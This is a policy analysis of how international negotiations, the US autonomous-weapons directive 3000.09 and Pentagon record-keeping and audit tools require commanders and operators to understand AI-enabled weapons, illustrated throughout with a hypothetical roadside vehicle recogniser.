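The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons in a binding treaty, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. If a commander doesn't understand a weapon, the remedy under the Declaration is better training. The ICRC's proposal covers weapons for which training can't help, because nobody could foresee their effects well enough.

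Governments have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which decides by consensus, negotiated the wording from 2024 to 2026. Its *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 characterises these weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. A recogniser that only alerts a soldier falls outside that description, but it would be part of such a weapon if it were built into a drone that struck what it flagged.

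The December text prohibited the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires. People can anticipate effects without knowing how a network computes its scores, but they need to know how the weapon performs and where they are sending it. The commander on the southern road lacked something close to this knowledge. The text also included a way to make effects easier to anticipate, by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks the weapon can carry out by itself. A commander who can't learn enough about a weapon can use these limits to reduce what they need to know.

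A separate provision, similar to paragraph G, said that states should ensure that the capabilities and limitations of these weapons, and their anticipated effects in different circumstances, "are understood", through testing and through training for operators and those in the chain of command. Another called for understandable interfaces. The wording did not include "sufficiently", but "should" made it weaker than the prohibition. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that wants a treaty, asked delegates in *Box IV* (2026) to delete the phrase that set these measures apart from states' legal obligations. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the interface and training measures because they contribute to users' "functional understanding", which the campaign called a key component of meaningful human control. Functional understanding requires less than knowing the mechanism, even though the campaign's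 position on the weapons is far stricter than that of the United States.

A draft of July 2026 went further towards the strong reading. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), one paragraph required the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC asked states to keep both this paragraph and the prohibition on unforeseeable effects because, in its view, the two put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

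The ICRC also proposed limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. Even if the weapon's recogniser identified the bus correctly every time and the commander knew its error rates exactly, the weapon might still hit the bus after it had become civilian again. The ICRC wants a limit on targets as well because understanding the system doesn't protect against a change in the facts after launch.

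At the Group's final session, from 31 August to 4 September, several governments tried to soften the explainability requirement with a qualifier. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript and not an official record, Australia argues that a weapon should be "sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable to inform the human judgment" and to keep its effects lawful. This is almost exactly the purpose reading, applied to a weapon instead of a person. Singapore supported the qualifier. Peru wanted the systems' capacities and limitations to be "fully understood", a standard that no commander could meet if it were taken literally.

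The United Kingdom also asked for "sufficiently" before "predictable". It said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are widely used technical terms without distinct legal meanings. It took tracing an AI system to mean reconstructing its history, its data and the logic behind its outputs, and considered this so close to explainability that the text didn't need the word "traceable". The Board had understood traceability mainly as keeping records, so the United Kingdom and the United States attach slightly different meanings to the word that names the US principle.

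Before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that its references to control and human judgment set no new legal standards, and that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data, according to another automatic United Nations transcript. The Group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report the following week and described a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. The December text said "are understood". If the chair's spoken summary follows the adopted wording, the standard moved from what people actually understand towards what they could understand, which was already the standard in NATO's principle. Austria complained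 at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

The elements in the report aren't binding. Anews reported that in November the treaty's Review Conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately, as 163 of them had urged in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

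## The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's most detailed requirements for understanding concern weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (the Directive) applies to every organisation in the department. It makes particular officials responsible for making weapons understandable, training the people who use them and, for some weapons, checking both before troops receive them.

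Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that day that the new version was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days. The department does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

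### Which systems the Directive covers

The Directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a given model do not.

Suppose an armed force installs the vehicle recogniser from the southern road in two drones. One drone strikes whatever the recogniser flags, which makes it autonomous. The other sends an operator a picture of each flagged vehicle and strikes only if the operator selects that vehicle, which makes it semi-autonomous. The Directive covers both and applies the same rules on interfaces, training and testing to each.

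The Directive does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines or anything that isn't a weapon system, so it excludes payroll and logistics software. Whether it covers Maven is less clear. Its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes weapon systems that use autonomy to cue potential targets to operators, which is close to what Maven does. But Maven is software that several weapons can use, and the Directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to the department's dictionary. If Maven counts as an intelligence tool, the Directive's duties don't apply to it, even though US forces used it to help choose targets in Iran.

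### The duty of care

The directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. This requirement doesn't mention understanding, though it arguably implies that a commander who sends out a drone without asking about its error rate has failed to take care.

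The directive places the explicit duties to create understanding of the weapons on the organisations that develop and buy them: the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. This is sensible, because a captain in the field can't run trials or redesign a display. But it also means that a commander who doesn't understand a weapon can fairly say that someone else was responsible for teaching them.

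The heads of the combatant commands, who run US operations around the world, must also use these weapons in a way that is consistent with how the weapons were designed, tested and certified, and how their operators were trained. If the testers tried the drone only in the desert, it would be hard to justify sending it out in snow. This duty gives commanders an indirect reason to find out what the testers did, because they can't comply without knowing it.

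### The interface

The Directive requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators", so that they can make informed decisions about engaging targets. Unlike NATO's principle, it specifies who must understand the system's interface, so one that only its engineers can follow would not meet the requirement.

The interface should make clear which actions the operator must take and which the weapon will take itself. It must give transparent feedback on the weapon's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions. The operator of the autonomous drone should be able to see whether it is still searching or has chosen a vehicle, and should know how to stop it. An operator who wrongly believes the drone is waiting for confirmation could let it kill people by mistake, however good its recogniser is. The Directive's glossary lists human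 error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of a weapon's failure.

A display can meet these requirements and still give no sign that the recogniser is failing. In a snowstorm, the camera and radio link may work normally, and the model will keep producing scores. The Directive doesn't require the interface to show a confidence score or to warn that conditions differ from those of the tests. It does require a weapon to end an engagement, or get more input from the operator, if it can't stay within the time, area and other constraints that the commander and operator intended. Weather could be one of those constraints, but only if someone had specified it and the drone could detect it. A clear way to switch the drone off also helps only if the operator notices a reason to use it.

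### Training, doctrine and procedures

Operators and commanders are supposed to learn such reasons in training. The organisations responsible for a weapon must establish training, doctrine and tactical procedures, and review them periodically, to ensure that both groups understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy". That understanding must cover realistic operational conditions, including what an enemy might do to the system.

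Paragraph G of the Declaration is similar, and the State Department published the Declaration's first draft three weeks after the Directive took effect. The Directive's wording is more demanding. It requires understanding without the Declaration's qualifier "sufficiently", and it covers enemy action, which the glossary illustrates with jamming, spoofing and decoys. For the drone, a course would have to cover how often the recogniser wrongly flags civilian vehicles, how much worse it gets in dust or snow, and how an enemy could fool it. It is less certain that the course would also have to explain that most alerts are wrong on a road with little military traffic. "Realistic operational conditions" can include the traffic, but the wording concerns the system's limitations, and the high share of wrong alerts comes from how few military vehicles use the road.

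Doctrine and procedures can partly make up for what people don't know. If a unit's procedures forbid firing on the recogniser's alerts in snow, an operator who has forgotten the error rate will still hold fire. But the rule protects people only in the conditions it was written for, and an operator who knows the reason for it is more likely to recognise a similar danger in fog.

The responsible organisations must also certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. Unlike the broader training duty, this requirement doesn't mention the system's limitations or extend to commanders. The difference may be a drafting accident, but it could still matter because certificates are easy to count. An inspector could find every operator's certificate in order even if none of them had learned about the system's limitations in snow, and would have no certificate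 to check for the commander who authorised the flight.

The Directive does not mention automation bias. It requires training that lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a good instructor would cover the bias. Ten months later, the Political Declaration made reducing automation bias an explicit aim.

### Testing in realistic conditions

People can be taught a weapon's limitations only after someone has found them. The Directive requires realistic developmental and operational testing however the department buys the weapon. The tests must show that it works as anticipated against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and must include an analysis of unanticipated behaviour. For a weapon with AI, testers also have to confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". This phrase could limit what they look for. If the requirements for the drone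 don't mention snow, the recogniser could pass without being tested on any snowy pictures, unless the testers insist that realistic conditions include winter.

The Directive's standard is "sufficient confidence", which it doesn't define numerically. It tasks the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering with overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but doesn't set any itself. The glossary says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. A commander therefore can't infer a weapon's error rate from the fact that it passed, and has to be told the rate.

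No clause expressly requires the testers to give their results to operators and commanders. The results go to the officials who oversee testing and approval, and should reach operators and commanders through the training that the responsible organisation designs. Figures could get lost on the way. For example, a report's separate false-alarm rates for desert, dust and snow might be replaced by a slide describing the recogniser as "highly accurate in most conditions".

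After the first operational tests, the Directive requires developers to test any changes to the system. The organisation that owns the weapon must also arrange monitoring to detect when a new design or environment calls for more testing. Testing must also confirm that the owners can rapidly reprogram the AI on new data. This is useful if an enemy finds a way to fool the recogniser, but every update can make an operator's knowledge out of date. An operator who has learned that tractors cause false alarms may find that a new version handles tractors well but misses lorries under camouflage nets. The Directive requires periodic review of operator training, but it doesn't tie that review to updates or set an interval.

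### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. Putting a prototype into operational use counts as fielding, so it needs approval even if the weapon is called an experiment.

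The officials check different things before development and before fielding. Before development, they verify that the design will allow appropriate human judgment, that the way the weapon selects targets accounts for risks to things that aren't targets, and that test plans and a preliminary legal review exist. They don't yet have to check training or whether operators can understand the interface. Before fielding, they must verify that trained operators can readily understand the interface, and that operators and commanders have adequate training and use it to understand the weapon's functioning, capabilities and limitations. The main check on understanding therefore comes late, when changing the design is expensive. The Directive does not require the officials to see the results of any test of what people learned from the training.

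Four groups of weapons need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and vessels with people on board, against urgent or mass attacks, and that engage only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by engaging only materiel;
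- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to materiel.

These weapons must still meet the rules on interfaces, training and testing, and they go through the department's ordinary approval procedures. The exemption is understandable for the defensive weapons, since incoming missiles are easier than lorries to distinguish from civilian objects. But a crew under mass attack has only seconds to intervene, so it must know the system's weaknesses before the attack starts.

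The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is more troubling. The autonomous version of the drone needs six signatures, but the semi-autonomous version needs none of them because an operator selects each vehicle. If the operator has a poor thermal picture and accepts nearly everything the recogniser marks, the two drones will strike almost the same vehicles. The Directive reserves its strongest safeguard for weapons that select targets without an operator, and relies on ordinary procedures to guard against an operator's bad choices.

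A weapon that has passed review needs another if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. The interpretation of "substantially" matters a great deal for software that its owners can retrain quickly. A working group from policy, testing, legal and AI offices can advise organisations on whether a weapon needs review, but only if they ask.

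In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review, which removes the requirement for senior approval and the checks that go with it. The separate duties on interfaces, training and testing still apply. A drone exempted from review would still need an interface that its operators understood, but senior officials wouldn't have to confirm that it had one. The Directive doesn't require the department to publish its approvals, refusals or waivers.

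The 2012 version already included a senior review. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and the working group. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision turned a vague process into one officials could follow, but set no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having a policy, but called the Directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. Both judgments can be right, because a clearer procedure helps developers comply without raising the standard for "appropriate" human judgment.

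### The kinds of understanding it requires

Most of the Directive's duties concern status and performance.

| Duty | People concerned | Kind of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate care | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon | None stated |
| Understandable interface | Trained operators | Status |
| Training, doctrine and procedures | Operators and commanders | Performance; mechanism in outline ("functioning") |
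| Certificate of training | Operators | Performance, but only capabilities |
| Testing | Testers and those who receive their results | Performance |
| Explainable technologies and data sources | "Relevant personnel" | Mechanism |
| Senior review | Senior officials | A check on the provisions for status and performance |

The Directive never requires anyone to know the reasons for a particular output. Its one reference to explainability requires "technologies and data sources" that are "explainable by relevant personnel". The odd choice of "by" makes the personnel the ones who explain. An engineer who can describe how a drone's image-recognition software works and where its training images came from would satisfy this requirement, even if nobody could tell why the drone had just marked a tractor as a target. It is possible, but strained, to read explaining a technology as including explaining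 what it produces.

The Directive doesn't require explanations, which is defensible for most weapons because their operators seldom have time to study them. This is harder to defend for the semi-autonomous drone at night, when the operator can't judge the picture by eye and the Directive doesn't require independent evidence either.

The clause on explainability requires "appropriate" interfaces and explainable technologies "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement or of interference by outsiders. The three texts leave open whether the standard for understanding a system should rise with those consequences. Steene and Jenks applied a scale of this kind to testing and safeguards under the Declaration, but not to understanding. The department has applied one to at least part of what makes US weapons understandable, so a drone that can kill should meet a higher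 standard than one that can only jam a radio.

### The AI Ethical Principles inside the Directive

The Directive reprints all five AI Ethical Principles and requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them, from design to use. It uses the 2020 wording of "traceable", which includes the word "with" that the 2021 memorandum dropped. So for weapons, good records are a means to understanding rather than part of what relevant personnel have to understand.

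The Directive gives the principles more force by attaching duties to them. Combatant commanders must use AI in these weapons consistently with the principles. The senior reviewers must verify before development that plans exist to ensure consistency, and before fielding that deployment and use will be consistent. If they aren't satisfied, they can refuse approval, and the department may not field the weapon. The principles themselves don't require a comparable review for the department's other AI systems.

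The review works only if officials can tell whether a weapon passes. "Appropriate understanding" is as hard to measure in a directive as in a memorandum, and without a testable requirement each reviewer has to decide what counts as appropriate. The drafters seem to have seen this problem, because they told the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer and its research chief to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles. One such requirement might be that nine in ten operators can name the conditions in which the recogniser fails.

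The department can enforce the principles for weapons that go through senior review. The principles also apply as policy to exempt weapons, but the three senior officials don't check whether those weapons comply. The Directive gives outsiders no role in enforcement and specifies no penalty for a commander who uses a weapon without understanding it.

### Memorandum 11 and the overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) (Memorandum 11), which sets policy for AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It requires the secretary to update the Directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and requires annual reviews after that. The update must account for rapid changes in AI, ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and fit the memorandum's broader policy.

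That policy gives reasons to expect both looser and stricter requirements. It blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and the senior review is an obvious candidate for removal. But the memorandum also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which requires people to know the system's status. Reliability and robustness concern performance. The memorandum doesn't mention explainability, traceability, human judgment or the AI Ethical Principles, so an update could drop the reference to the principles without contradicting it.

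Memorandum 11 also ordered a curriculum within 120 days to train relevant personnel to use AI in accordance with guidance and to keep up with the "current AI frontier", including its capabilities and limitations. Paragraph G has similar wording, but it concerns the particular systems that personnel use. A commander who follows the latest language models may still not know how a particular drone behaves in dust.

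Commentators disagreed about how far the update should go. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned a week after the memorandum was signed that it could radically change the American approach to warfare with AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued in July for updating the definitions without replacing them. Even a modest change to the definition of "semi-autonomous" could matter, because it determines which weapons are exempt from senior review.

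The department appears from public reports to have missed the September deadline. At the end of that month it was still rewriting the Directive and had produced no new version, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report. No later report of a new text had appeared by early December. A new version could exist without having been made public. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, and Memorandum 11 provides for a classified annex. However, the department cleared the 2023 Directive for public release and briefed reporters on it, so a secret replacement would break with its practice.

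The Post's report also contains a hint about American thinking. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that US and Russian diplomats removed requirements from the UN text on autonomous weapons over about 15 hours on the last day of the September session. The deleted passages required predictable and reliable operation and a human check of targets that AI had selected. The Post noted that they resembled parts of the Directive. This is weak evidence about the update, since governments often refuse to make international commitments to rules they already impose domestically.

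When a new text appears, the first clause to check is the requirement to train commanders as well as operators. If the revision kept only the operators' certificate, a commander could lawfully authorise a weapon without being trained on it, and the United States would fall short of paragraph G, which covers those who approve a system's use.

The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and its mission includes building unmanned weapons quickly with industry. The 2023 Directive requires the military departments, the defence agencies and, among the combatant commands, only Special Operations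 Command to design understandable interfaces, train commanders and certify operators. Unless the update to the Directive adds the new command, the command could develop autonomous weapons without having these duties itself.

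## Records and audits

When a recogniser is used in a war zone, the engineers and testers who know its weaknesses are usually elsewhere, so the commander depends on what they wrote down. The US "traceable" principle and paragraph F of the Declaration both call for these records to be transparent and auditable. A record is auditable if somebody who didn't write it can check it against other evidence, such as the training images or trial logs.

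Engineers have standard forms for much of this. Besides the datasheets that the Defense Innovation Board pointed to, they use model cards, which describe one trained model and its measured performance, and system cards, which describe the whole product around the model. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration says in *AI System Disclosures* that such disclosures are more useful for accountability when they are regular and standardised than when each developer decides what to disclose.

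### The worksheets and the Toolkit

Two offices in the Department of Defense wrote tools to help projects keep such records. The first, the Defense Innovation Unit, buys prototypes from commercial technology companies. It released its Responsible AI Guidelines on 15 November 2021, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI* (2021). Researchers from the Software Engineering Institute collaborated on the guidelines. In VentureBeat's *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021), a spokesperson called them "highly prescriptive", unlike most ethics guidelines.

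The Guidelines consist of flow charts and worksheets for the planning, development and deployment phases. MeriTalk reported that companies and officials answer questions about the system, including who it might harm and how. Jared Dunnmon, a technical director at the unit, told Federal News Network that the unit had intended the Guidelines for its own programmes.

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced the second tool, the Responsible AI Toolkit, on 14 November 2023. It is a web application that builds on the unit's worksheets and lists more than 70 industry tools and practices, according to CDAO's *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*.

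The Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* takes a project through six steps, whose initials spell SHIELD:

1. **S**et foundations: the team finds the laws and policies that apply and writes down each risk as a "Statement of Concern".
2. **H**one operationalizations: it decides how to measure each concern.
3. **I**mprove and innovate: it tries to reduce the risks.
4. **E**valuate progress: it measures whether that worked.
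5. **L**og for traceability: it checks that the documents are in order and shares what it learned.
6. **D**etect via continuous monitoring: it watches for falling performance in use.

A Statement of Concern for the recogniser might be that tractors with trailers set off false alarms. The statement stays on file through all six steps, so a later reader can see what the team did about it. Some questions are labelled "gate", and the team should settle these before it moves to the next stage of development. The team may have to set its own threshold for passing a gate, so two projects could pass the same gate with very different error rates.

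### The recogniser from requirement to fielding

The table shows the main records a project team would have produced if it had used the Toolkit for the recogniser on the southern road. The entries and the division of work are invented, and real projects divide the work in different ways.

| Record | Written by | Written for | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Programme manager and future users | Engineers and testers | Alerts from a roadside camera, by day; a person checks each one |
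| Data provenance | Data engineers, often a contractor's | Testers and auditors | 40,000 images, nearly all from two desert sites; contractor's staff labelled them |
| Model version | Engineers | Testers and maintainers | Version 1.3 |
| Test results | Testers | Officials who approve fielding, then commanders | Flags 90% of military and 5% of civilian vehicles in dry daylight |
| Known failure conditions | Testers and engineers | Operators and commanders | False alarms on tractors with trailers; nobody has tested it in snow |
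| Changes after fielding | Maintainers | Testers, operators and commanders | Version 1.4 handles tractors better but misses lorries under camouflage nets |

Teams define a system's intended use first, and that definition limits all later work. The Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* tells teams to frame requirements in operational terms and to include all the situations and conditions they expect. If the requirements don't mention snow, for example, testers have less reason to test the system in it.

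In the assessment stage, the Department of Defense has the team record on a data card how it collected, labelled and cleaned its images, whether it collected too few of some kinds, and whether the data is out of date. A tester who read that nearly all the images came from two desert sites would know to check how the system performs in other terrain.

At the next stage, development and acquisition, the Department of Defense's *RAI Toolkit* requires the team to consider whether its purchase requirements cover documentation, usage rights and access for auditing the model. This is the right time to raise these needs, because a company has little reason to hand over records that the contract didn't mention. The team also considers whether people with different roles and levels of expertise can understand the documents.

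The same stage includes a question about a "traceability matrix", a table that links each version of the model to its test results. Without one, a commander could run version 1.4 while relying on the false-alarm rate of version 1.3.

The Department of Defense suggests procedures at deployment for logging failures, finding their causes, and auditing the system, its components and its operators. Auditing operators can reveal automation bias that testing the model would not. About two in three alerts on the southern road are wrong, so if the log shows an operator confirming 50 in a row, that operator is almost certainly not checking them. In the last of the seven Toolkit stages listed in the department's *Executive Summary*, the team monitors and retrains the system, plans its retirement and records lessons.

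### What happened when companies filled in the worksheets

The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* reports that eleven companies tried the Guidelines in 2022, and that some companies' first answers were too short to show whether the project complied. The unit estimated that completing an acceptable worksheet took roughly two to six hours, depending on the risk, and advised officials to include the work in the contract so that companies could price it.

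One company was reluctant to say how it checked for unintended bias because it feared revealing details of its algorithm. The unit resolved this by promising confidentiality and explaining that it wanted a description of the company's metrics, for which source code was neither necessary nor sufficient. This suggests that an auditor can learn a good deal about performance without inspecting the model's internals, though one case is weak evidence.

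The findings on the period after deployment are more worrying. In many cases the department had neither the staff nor the tools to monitor a system's performance, so it relied on the vendor. Customers rarely set aside money for monitoring, and most vendors with deployed systems were slow to share how they ran and updated their models. As far as the Defense Innovation Unit knew, nobody in the defence enterprise had yet audited a deployed AI system, nearly three years after the department adopted the principle that includes the word "auditable". The situation may have improved since.

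The unit also wrote that a project could complete the process successfully by bringing problems to light and documenting them, even if it didn't resolve them. This encourages companies to be honest, but it limits what a completed worksheet proves. A commander who hears that the recogniser "went through the Guidelines" still has to ask whether the problem with tractors was resolved.

### Are the tools mandatory, and does anyone still use them?

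Neither tool is mandatory across the Department of Defense. The Defense Innovation Unit describes its Guidelines as programme recommendations, although a contract can oblige a company to follow them. The Toolkit is voluntary and, according to the department, "does not, in itself, possess any legal or policy authority".

The Toolkit could still matter for weapons that need senior review under the Directive, because their developers must show that they have plans to comply with the AI Ethical Principles. The department suggested using the Toolkit for this, but a copy of the guide from September 2025 listed the package of documents for such reviews as still "in development". Developers may also satisfy the reviewers in another way.

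There is no public confirmation that project teams still used either tool in 2026. The Toolkit was online in late 2025, and neither office appears to have publicly withdrawn its tool. GAO treated the wider "Responsible AI" approach as current in its October 2026 survey, but that does not show that teams still used these two tools.

In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed CDAO, which had reported directly to him, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Breaking Defense reported that the under secretary, Emil Michael, took control of the Defense Innovation Unit the same month. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), CDAO's Andrew Mapes said the change had refocused his office on carrying out Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of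 January 2026.

That strategy doesn't discuss trust between a machine and its operator, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. A voluntary tool needs an office to promote it, and these offices now have other priorities. Teams may well have quietly stopped using both tools, but this is a guess.

### The software instruction of September 2026

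The Department of War now has a binding rule on some of the same records. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), Instruction 8430.01, took effect on 8 September. It is a formal instruction, unlike the 2021 memorandum on the principles, and it applies to every component of the department, including the combatant commands. Software in early research and prototyping is exempt until it moves into acquisition or operational use. The instruction also has a procedure for exceptions.

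Its transparency clause requires software teams to keep a record of "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". The record goes into an evidence package and serves a similar purpose to a software bill of materials, which lists the components used to build a program. The stated aim is to allow risk assessment and "traceability of AI-driven components".

The clause can be read in two ways. On the natural reading, a team that used a coding assistant to write the program that puts the recogniser's alerts on the operator's screen must record which assistant and version it used. The clause supports this reading because it belongs to a paragraph headed "AI in Software Development". *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) and MeriTalk both describe the AI provisions in those terms.

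It is less clear whether the team must record the 40,000 desert images that trained the recogniser. One could argue that it must, because training data "generates" a model and a model is software. The reference to AI-driven components gives this reading some support. The department could settle the question with one sentence of guidance. Until it does, a team could document its coding assistant carefully and still leave out the training images.

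A neighbouring clause applies more clearly to the recogniser. For each "AI-enabled capability", it requires components to assess the risks of the particular use, define measurable performance benchmarks, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and monitor the benchmarks continuously during operation. This makes binding some of what the Toolkit only recommended, and it addresses the weak monitoring that the Defense Innovation Unit found in 2022. The AI paragraph uses some terms from the AI Ethical Principles, such as "reliable" and "unintended bias", but does not mention the principles.

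The clause doesn't require anyone to list the conditions in which the system fails, so a benchmark of 90 per cent in dry daylight could satisfy it. The evidence packages are meant mainly for the officials who authorise software and manage its risks, and much of the evidence has to be machine-readable. None of the AI provisions requires a summary for the people who operate the system or order its use, and the AI training they require is for development teams.

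### Models the buyer can't inspect

The recogniser's data card depends on someone letting the government see where the images came from. Such access is less likely with a commercial general-purpose model, such as a language model that summarises intelligence reports. The company that built it trained it on an enormous collection of text to serve many customers, and may treat the contents as a trade secret.

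In July 2025 the department awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to four leading AI companies, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). These were "other transaction agreements", which generally fall outside the federal procurement rules. Such agreements give companies flexibility over matters such as intellectual property, but GAO had earlier found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency compared with ordinary contracts.

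Federal guidance improves the buyer's position somewhat. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. According to GAO's summary, agencies should include contract terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy and dependence on a single vendor. The memorandum also encourages agencies to test a product before awarding the contract, to understand its capabilities and limitations. For independent evaluations, they should use data that the vendor can't access and that resembles the data the system will process in use. For "high-impact" uses, agencies should state in the solicitation what transparency and documentation vendors must provide.

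None of the terms in GAO's summary gives the buyer a general right to inspect training data. The memorandum probably matters more for the department's office software than for targeting, because OMB's AI memoranda exempt national security systems.

The September 2026 instruction adds contract terms for the AI tools that developers use on the department's proprietary software. Vendors must guarantee not to use government data or prompts to train public or outside models, and must let designated authorities audit and monitor use of the tools. An auditor could therefore check what developers typed into a coding assistant, but the clause gives no right to see what the vendor trained the assistant on.

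The Department of Defense also has to order the documents in its contracts. In November 2025 it replaced its 1993 procedures on technical data with a new manual, *Acquisition and Management of Contractor-Prepared Data* (2025). But buying rules written for hardware may not suit a product that keeps changing. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) question whether the existing acquisition pathways can keep pace with AI's dependence on changing data and models.

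GAO's April 2026 report shows how records can be missing even when nobody is concealing them. The 13 acquisitions it reviewed at four agencies, including Maven, are too few and varied to generalise from. Officials told GAO that the department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get the technology quickly. Because the contracts lacked clear requirements, they couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They have since added performance requirements and more specific terms on data rights, but after a two-day meeting on those rights they still wanted more training in the contract clauses.

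A civilian case in the same report is closer to the recogniser. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used a model to assess disaster damage from aerial images. Officials noticed that it had trouble distinguishing between types of dwelling, and expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the feedback, and the agency then kept the vendor for another 12 months. Colleagues elsewhere in the country could have relied on the model without learning about this weakness.

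None of the four agencies, including the Department of Defense, had a policy that required officials to record such lessons systematically. GAO recommended that each adopt one, and all four agreed.

A buyer who can't see the training data can still measure a model's performance, which is what the commander needs for many decisions. An analyst could give a language model 500 old intelligence reports and count how often its summaries leave out something important. The result applies only to that kind of report and that version of the model. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers and updates it, the buyer's test results may describe a version that is no longer in use. Contracts should at least require notice of new versions and allow time to repeat the test.

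### What records can tell a commander

The commander on the southern road can learn from good records how the recogniser performed under test conditions. Even complete records don't include the traffic, so somebody has to check that on the spot.

An operator can't learn from records why the recogniser has just flagged a particular lorry. If records show that nearly all the training images came from the desert, an engineer can reasonably suspect that this explains false alarms in a green valley, but someone has to examine the output to test that. The Toolkit goes beyond records and includes a question about whether the system automatically provides an explanation in its output, though a team can answer no and carry on.

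Records also cannot predict how the recogniser will behave in untested conditions, although they can show which conditions are untested. The Toolkit also points to software that estimates a model's uncertainty or detects inputs unlike its training data, which could warn an operator during a snowstorm. This software needs testing too, because a program's estimate of its own reliability can be badly wrong, as happened with the Air Force's experimental missile program.

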